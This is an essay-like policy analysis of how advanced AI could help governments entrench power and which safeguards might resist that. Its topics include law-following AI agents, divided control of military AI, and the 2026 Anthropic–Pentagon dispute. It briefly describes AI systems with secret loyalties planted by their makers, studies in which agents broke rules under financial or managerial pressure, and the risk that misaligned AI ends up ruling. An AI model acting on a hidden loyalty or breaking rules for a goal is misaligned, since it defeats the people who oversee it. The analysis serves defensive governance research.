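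New technologies and ways of living also change what people value and who has power. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. For a government to stay entrenched through such changes, AI would have to let it control which inventions people could use, or give it such a large lead that no invention could help a weaker group catch up.

An internal rebellion can succeed if the government's own supporters launch it or stand aside, or if the rebels defeat the supporters who stay loyal. Obedient AI soldiers and officials would neither rebel nor stand aside, but the government would still need overwhelming force to keep rebels from defeating them.

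These tasks conflict. A government that stops technological progress to protect its values will become vulnerable to any rival that does not. If it keeps inventing to compete, it will keep exposing itself and its AI to change. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether rivals still exist.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Governments could also become less accountable without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work, citizens lose much of their leverage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the loss could be permanent, because displaced workers might have no new kind of job to move into, while the owners of AI could turn their wealth into political power.

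Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from workers' wages and spending. If a general strike stops that revenue for a month, the government loses almost $7 billion. If automated companies instead provide $95 billion of the total and keep running, the same strike costs the government about $400 million, and it can wait for the strikers to run out of money.

People can have political influence without being economically useful. Most pensioners do not work or fight, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil, which takes few people to produce, but the country was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Where elections work, citizens could keep considerable power after losing their jobs, but they would find it much harder to stop a government from ending elections.

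Great wealth might also make governments more stable. Djuve and colleagues find that regimes break down less often in richer countries and when the economy is growing. An AI boom might therefore protect whichever government was in power when it began, including a democratic one. But that pattern comes from economies that depended on human workers, and it may not hold in an economy that does not.

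*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which people still vote and parliaments still pass budgets, but AI makes the decisions that matter. Institutions keep reacting to whatever causes outrage, delegate more of their work to AI and gradually lose the ability to deliberate. This would be a strange form of entrenchment, because the politicians in office would have lost control as well. The scenario is speculation about a distant future, presented without evidence of how likely it is.

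All of these arguments concern AI that can do nearly all paid work. Current systems can do much of what programmers and clerks do, but governments still need people to build roads, staff hospitals and fight wars, and still depend heavily on taxing wages.

### Rivals, factions and faulty AI

No government today has the worldwide dominance that Finnveden and colleagues assume, and several governments that might want it have nuclear weapons. But rivalry could end without conquest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let countries make commitments they cannot take back, such as a promise to retaliate after an attack. Finnveden and colleagues think governments with different values might also build AI systems to enforce a compromise. Autocracies could use such an agreement to protect one another from revolts.

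A ruling group would first have to agree on which goals the AI should preserve. In an ordinary autocracy, a faction that loses an argument may get another chance in a few years. If the decision is permanent, the losers have a strong reason to stage a coup before it takes effect. The group could reduce the stakes by starting with arrangements meant to last a few decades and extending them later, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, but that would also give its members more time to fall out.

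Succession would remain dangerous for as long as people were in charge. Suppose a government has only a 0.1% chance of falling in a normal year, but hands over to a new leader every 30 years and has a 20% chance of collapsing each time. Its chance of lasting 300 years is about 8%, compared with 74% without the handovers. A ruler who trusted AI and wanted his system to outlive him would therefore gain a lot from a single, permanent handover to it.

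*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states rely on threats and on loyalty to the nation or the party, but nobody can frighten an AI system into obeying, and it can only simulate loyalty. They would also have to deal with large numbers of redundant and disaffected citizens.

Finnveden and colleagues would rely on testing and resetting AI systems rather than threatening them. But a majority vote among copies of a system would not catch a flaw that every copy shared and the tests had missed. Such a flaw could bring down an entrenched government without returning power to the public. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world.

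Perfectly obedient AI would not protect a government from its own leader's mistakes. Sonin notes in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that many dictatorships make a series of disastrous decisions, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's on Kuwait. AI that carried out orders like these would only speed up the disaster. If the AI refused, it might save the regime, but the leader would no longer be fully in charge.

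### From feasible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in would be feasible. They consider it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens, but they do not estimate how likely lock-in is to happen.

Some rulers would have strong personal reasons to try to stay in power. Geddes and colleagues find that 69% of leaders of personalist dictatorships, in which one man controls policy and appointments, faced exile, prison or death after losing office. Among dictators of all types who fell along with their regimes, 60% escaped these fates if a democracy followed, but only 27% did if another autocracy took over.

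People with better motives might also want some arrangements to be permanent, for example to protect basic rights or ban weapons that could destroy civilisation. The same methods could, in principle, protect a system in which voters can change everything except their right to vote. Finnveden and colleagues expect a world with AGI to be rich enough to maintain this kind of stability, and think getting the people involved to agree is the larger obstacle.

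They also argue that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, society will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, for example, the chance of entering one within 1,000 years is 63%. But the yearly chance may not stay fixed. If it began at 0.1% and halved every 50 years, the total chance would never exceed about 7%.

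## Safeguards that could keep power open to challenge

Most safeguards against entrenchment are weakened because the government they restrain also administers them. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the measures it recommends against AI-enabled coups. It still expects them to help, because a leader would need other people's cooperation to remove some of them, rules that impose little burden and are well argued are harder to abolish, and some leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity.

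Safeguards can also make a government less capable. A rule that stops a minister from searching tax files for dirt on opponents may also stop an inspector from finding fraud.

### Keeping databases apart

If agencies keep their records separate, an incumbent will find it harder to search a particular opponent's records for an offence or to identify the voters most worth paying. The law would list the purposes for which one agency may obtain another's data. The separation also has to be technical, because an official whose password opens every agency's records can ignore the law. Each agency could hold its own encryption keys and record every outside request in a log that the requesting agency cannot edit.

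Keeping agencies' records completely separate would lose money to fraud, which benefits and tax offices catch by matching records. But many checks don't require a copy of the other agency's files. A benefits office can ask the tax office whether a claimant earned more than €20,000 and get a yes or no. It learns nothing about the person's employer or donations, and a series of queries about opposition candidates would stand out in the log. Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-enhancing technologies, which include such methods.

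Courts and data protection authorities would enforce the separation between databases, but usually only after somebody complained, which can be too late. By the time a judge suspended the US tax agency's arrangement with immigration officers, the officers had already had taxpayers' addresses for three months. An incumbent can defeat this safeguard by copying the data in bulk once, and a later government that separates the databases again can't be sure it has found every copy.

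### Expiry dates for emergency systems

Governments often build intrusive systems in a crisis, when few people object. China's health codes and Hungary's vaccine mailing list both began as pandemic measures, and officials later used both for political purposes. In Lawfare's 2026 research agenda, Cullen O'Keefe, Alan Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter expect presidents to rely more on emergency powers because AI-driven security threats will move fast. An expiry date would require the government to switch off an emergency system and delete its data on a fixed day unless the legislature votes to keep it.

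If a state of emergency lapses unless the legislature approves it, its supporters have to win the vote instead of its opponents. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall. Both houses of Congress voted to end it, but he vetoed the resolution, and they lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. If the emergency had needed Congress's approval to continue, either house could have ended it by withholding approval.

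Expiry dates reduce state capacity only slightly once the crisis is over, though letting a system lapse during a real emergency could do harm. The bigger problem is that legislatures renew powers out of habit. Congress repeatedly extended some of the temporary surveillance powers it created after the September 2001 attacks, and let them lapse only in 2020. Requiring a larger majority at each renewal would make routine extensions harder, but it would not have stopped Hungary's Fidesz, with its two-thirds majority.

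### The European ban on some predictive policing

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the act but left this ban in place. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Commission's guidelines also leave most systems that predict where crimes will occur outside the ban.

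The ban makes it harder for a government to treat a score as grounds for harassing somebody, as the sheriff's office did in Pasco County, Florida. It probably does little to hinder crime prevention, because there is little evidence that such scores prevent crime without other support. But the ban's reach depends heavily on the word "solely", because a police force could try to avoid it by having an officer sign off each score or by arguing that past arrests are objective facts.

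National regulators enforce the ban, and each country decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies. An incumbent who controls the regulator can leave the ban unenforced. He can also relabel a police system as a national security system, since the act exempts systems used only for national security. But he cannot repeal the ban without the agreement of other governments and the European Parliament, and the Commission can take a country that ignores the act to the EU's Court of Justice.

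### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Human officials can refuse to misuse a database or a police system. If AI agents replace them, the agents will need to be able to refuse too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require this, above all for agents that work for governments. A law-following agent would be loyal to the person directing it, but only within the law. The paper calls agents without that limit "AI henchmen".

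They illustrate the danger with a prison warden who wants to make an example of a disrespectful prisoner. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's daily medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating a constitutional right, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the medical staff did not know the note was false, and in some states immunity protects the state.

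Because fear of prosecution would not restrain an AI agent, O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to test agents before using them in sensitive roles, and to reject any that score too low. Courts could set aside decisions made by agents that were not law-following, and Congress could make it easier for victims to sue the government. The government's own AI agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked a certificate. Manufacturers might build chips that ran only certified agents.

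All this testing would slow a government down, and O'Keefe and colleagues call the possible loss of state capacity perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. They are optimistic that well-designed rules can limit the loss. They are also sceptical of keeping AI agents out of government altogether, since a government may need them to supervise private AI systems and keep up with foreign rivals. Law-following agents in private hands could also leave the state with fewer violations to police.

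### Deciding what the law requires

To refuse illegal orders, an AI agent must be able to recognise them. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it may reach a conclusion that no court would accept and act on it in thousands of cases. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule. But some rules that bind the executive almost never come before a court. The agent also has to ignore some facts that would help it predict the result. It should not treat an order as lawful because the judge takes bribes or because the president would pardon everyone involved.

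*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting in Cambridge in August 2025, where more than forty scholars discussed such problems. They considered whether an AI agent should follow the words of a law or its purpose. Suppose a law forbids the police to photograph protesters without a warrant, and an officer asks an agent to reconstruct their faces from laser scans. An agent that followed the words might agree, while one that considered the purpose would probably refuse. Court judgments are an imperfect guide for training such agents, because judges often leave out part of their reasoning. The scholars also doubted that agents should obey every law perfectly, since legislators write some rules without expecting full compliance.

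In the United States, it is also unclear whose interpretation of the law AI agents should follow. The president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If agents followed these, one favourable legal opinion could make all of them cooperate. If they followed the courts instead, a single district judge might change the behaviour of every agent in the government. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges picked at random from around the country.

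Forethought warns against training agents to defer completely to any committee, even a supreme court. If a court suddenly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, soldiers would probably ignore it, but agents trained to defer to it would obey. Forethought tentatively suggests that agents instead predict what the judges would say if they were in their right minds and acting in good faith, although this standard is harder to define.

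An agent could still be useful without settling every hard case. It could refuse clearly illegal orders, such as an order to change vote totals, and pass doubtful ones to a named official who would have to answer for the decision. It would be much less useful against an incumbent who changes the law first. Fidesz wrote Hungary's electoral system into law, so an agent that followed the law would have helped run it.

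### How well current agents follow rules

Current agents are not reliable enough for this role. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, tested twelve models. Under identical conditions, the most compliant followed the rules 46 percentage points more often than the least compliant. Financial incentives and demands from managers caused large failures across the twelve, and writing the rule into an agent's standing instructions was not enough to prevent them. Stating the penalty could lead to more violations, because an agent might then weigh the fine against the gain.

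Other tests have had similar results. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tended to prioritize finishing the task over obeying American copyright law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave agents ordinary requests in six areas of EU law. Giving them the text of the relevant regulation helped them comply, but some agents still broke it.

None of these studies tested whether an agent would help a leader stay in power, so they are indirect evidence. The large differences between models suggest that buyers could get much better compliance by choosing carefully. But a government that wanted obedience could use the same test results to pick the model least likely to refuse.

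Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that certifying a model before deployment cannot alone guarantee that it will behave lawfully afterwards. An agency could retrain a certified model or put it under pressures that the test did not include. Someone outside the agency would therefore have to keep checking the model while it is in use.

### AI for legislatures, courts and the opposition

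A government could gain a large advantage if its leaders alone had the best AI for planning and persuasion. Forethought recommends making these abilities public where possible. Where that is too dangerous, it wants trusted outsiders, including legislators from several parties, to get the same access as the head of state. It would restrict weapons-design abilities much more tightly, and give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems.

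A government that can afford to run 10,000 AI agents has an advantage over an opposition party that can afford ten, even if both have access to the same model. For the same reason, legislatures and courts would need their own computing budgets and staff who know how to use the technology. This would cost money and create some risk of leaks, but it would take little capacity away from the executive.

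Lawfare's research agenda includes the question of whether government AI could also be designed to report to other branches of government. Agents might send a congressional committee regular updates, comply automatically with court orders, or alert Congress to serious abuses. An AI auditor might examine a secret programme and report whether it broke the law without revealing anything else. Nobody has shown that such systems would work, but they would matter because overseers can make little use of AI without access to the records.

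The legislature could fund its own AI and write these duties into law. An incumbent whose party controls the legislature could cut its funding or ignore its reports, so opposition members need their own access to the AI. This makes Forethought's insistence on including all major parties sensible.

### Several suppliers and divided command

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve the public but its makers trained it to serve one person or group. To reduce this danger, Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several independent suppliers. The suppliers must not all depend on the same underlying AI. If three firms build a country's drones but use one company's AI to design and fly them, whoever corrupted that AI might control all three fleets.

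Auditors could look for secret loyalties by examining a model's training data and code. A developer could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store it in several places, so that inspectors could later tell whether anyone had altered the model. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was there from the start.

A military that buys AI from several suppliers has to pay for duplicate contracts and make different systems work together. The legislature can require the use of several suppliers in procurement law, and auditors can check whether the military complies. An incumbent might get around the requirement by claiming an emergency exemption or choosing suppliers whose owners all depend on his favour.

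Forethought also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. One way to ensure this is to keep the ordinary chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines. Suppose an army has 10,000 armed robots and a coup leader needs 2,000 of them to hold the capital. If a single console controls them all, he needs access only to that console. Dividing the robots among 50 officers, with 200 each, would force him to win over ten officers, and any officer he approached might expose him.

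Alternatively, large groups of machines could act together but accept new orders only if several senior people approved them, and perhaps a court could veto illegal orders. Forethought suggests an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement and, more tentatively, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would then deal with an uprising, and they could refuse orders, as some did in South Korea.

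These arrangements could slow a military down when it needs to act quickly. A country under missile attack can't wait for six signatures, so it would need looser rules for defence than for sending machines into its own cities. Lawfare also raises the possibility that an enemy could exploit limits that commanders cannot override. A legislature could enforce divided command through the defence budget. A president could undo it by replacing the officers with loyalists one at a time, but this would take longer than changing a password, and people would notice.

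### Protecting officials who refuse or speak out

Legal protection for civil servants keeps an incumbent from punishing officials who refuse or expose illegal orders. Forethought recommends protecting whistleblowers from retaliation and giving them secure ways to report abuse. Lawfare asks whether AI could give them an anonymous, untraceable way to reach Congress and inspectors general. Such a channel would help against leaders who use document and phone records to find the source of a leak.

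These protections make it harder to dismiss officials who are lazy or corrupt. Narrow rules would limit this problem. They should cover a tax inspector who refuses to open a file on the president's rival, but not one who takes bribes or blocks a lawful policy because he dislikes it.

American law protects federal employees who refuse to break the law, but relies on other officials to enforce that protection. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. He also removed a member of the board that hears employees' appeals. The board then went months without enough members to decide cases, so employees still had their legal rights but had nowhere to get a final ruling. Giving them direct access to the ordinary courts would make the protection more secure, though slower and more expensive.

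An incumbent can also get around the protection by automating the protected jobs. A legislature could prevent this by reserving some decisions for people, such as approving an arrest or certifying an election result. The rule would do little if officials approved whatever the software proposed, so they would need enough time and information to disagree with it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies are another possible check, because they set the terms on which governments use their models and can train the models to refuse some requests. Forethought considers contracts between companies and governments a particularly promising way to divide power, and thinks a leader cannot unilaterally remove limits that a company enforces technically. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department tested this.

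Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree, and it refused. In early March he declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

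According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Trump banned the company across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars. The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations.

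The courts have disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation Hegseth had made under a different law, and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses it considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

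In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

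So far, Forethought has been right that a government cannot easily remove a company's limits on how its models are used, but the Pentagon could drop the company as a supplier. Having several suppliers made this easier. Buying from four firms makes a military safer if one of them has corrupted its models, but it also lets the military do without a firm that refuses its requests.

The appeals court's reasoning could also count against law-following AI. A defence ministry may regard a model that refuses orders the model considers illegal as the kind of unreliable product the majority described. If Congress required the same refusals from every supplier, no company would lose business by building them in, and officials could not choose a model without them.

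### Government control over releases

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were not available again until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October 2026, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

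Governments have good reasons to see a powerful model early. They can test whether it helps people build weapons, and they can fix weaknesses in their own computers before hackers find them. Forethought itself suggests that regulators might have to approve some dangerous developments in advance. It also wants legislators, auditors and several parties to share access. If only the executive has early access, the incumbent has up to a month with better tools than anyone else.

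Control over release dates also gives officials a way to punish a company. A developer can lose customers and investors over a three-week delay. If officials impose the delay because of the company's limits on surveillance, they need not say so, and outsiders cannot easily check. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) describes the government's secrecy about how the framework works. A statute with published criteria, a right of appeal and reports to both parties in Congress would keep most of the safety benefit and make this kind of pressure harder to hide.

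The June withdrawal also exposes a weakness in shared access. An opposition party or a court that relied on those two models would presumably have lost them too. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's computers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. Legislatures and parties would be wise to keep a downloaded model in reserve, even if it is less capable.

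### Whether companies should limit governments

One objection to relying on companies is that nobody elected them. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance can also refuse to help with tax collection, or offer one political party better terms than another. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to give systems secret loyalties, so these leaders need at least as much supervision as ministers do.

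While good alternatives exist, a company can fairly reply that it is only deciding what to sell, and that the government remains free to buy elsewhere or change the law. But if one company had far better AI than the others, its refusal would come close to a veto over public policy. Anthropic chose its two limits itself, and they went further than the law, which is why it would not accept "any lawful use". Limits set by a legislature would not give a company this power over policy.

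The opposite objection is that companies are too easy to coerce. Lawfare's contributors worry about government attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warned that American firms risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business and to go to court. A smaller firm, or one that depended on defence contracts, might have given in without anyone hearing about it.

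Both objections have merit, so a company's limits work best as a stopgap and a public warning. Congress and the public learned from Anthropic's refusal that the Pentagon wanted contracts without these two restrictions, and might otherwise never have known. It is then up to elected legislators to decide whether the restrictions should bind every supplier.

### Which safeguards would last

The list below ranks the safeguards from most to least likely to survive a hostile incumbent. The ranking is a judgement based on how many people outside his control he would have to win over or remove, and how slow and visible that would be. It assumes that courts and a legislature still function, because none of these measures would do much to constrain a ruler who had closed them.

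| Rank | Safeguard | How an incumbent could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI that legislatures, courts and opposition parties run themselves | Cut their budgets and deny them records |
| 2 | The EU ban on some predictive policing | Leave it unenforced, or claim national security |
| 3 | Divided command over military AI | Replace the officers one at a time |
| 4 | Expiry dates | Win every renewal vote |
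| 5 | Law-following AI and several suppliers, both required by statute | Change or reinterpret the law, or claim an exemption |
| 6 | Separate databases | Make one bulk copy |
| 7 | Legal protection for officials | Disable the appeal bodies, or automate the jobs |
| 8 | Limits set by AI companies | Punish the company and switch to another |

Shared access comes first because the people who hold it have their own reasons to keep it, and a downloaded model keeps working after the government turns against its owner. But shared access does not stop an abuse by itself. Divided command stops abuses more directly, and it might deserve first place in a country that already had many military robots.

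Legal protection for officials ranks low only because a determined leader can disable it quickly. While it lasts, it may do more good than any safeguard ranked above it, since governments still depend on people for most of their work. Law-following AI would move up the list if developers learned to build refusals that nobody could train away and several institutions had to agree before a new model replaced the old one. Separate databases would move up if agencies could answer only narrow questions and could not export a whole file.

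The measures near the bottom are often the quickest to adopt. A company can change its terms in a day, but dividing military command or giving a legislature its own AI may take years and needs the sitting government's cooperation. A government is most likely to cooperate if it expects to lose office soon.
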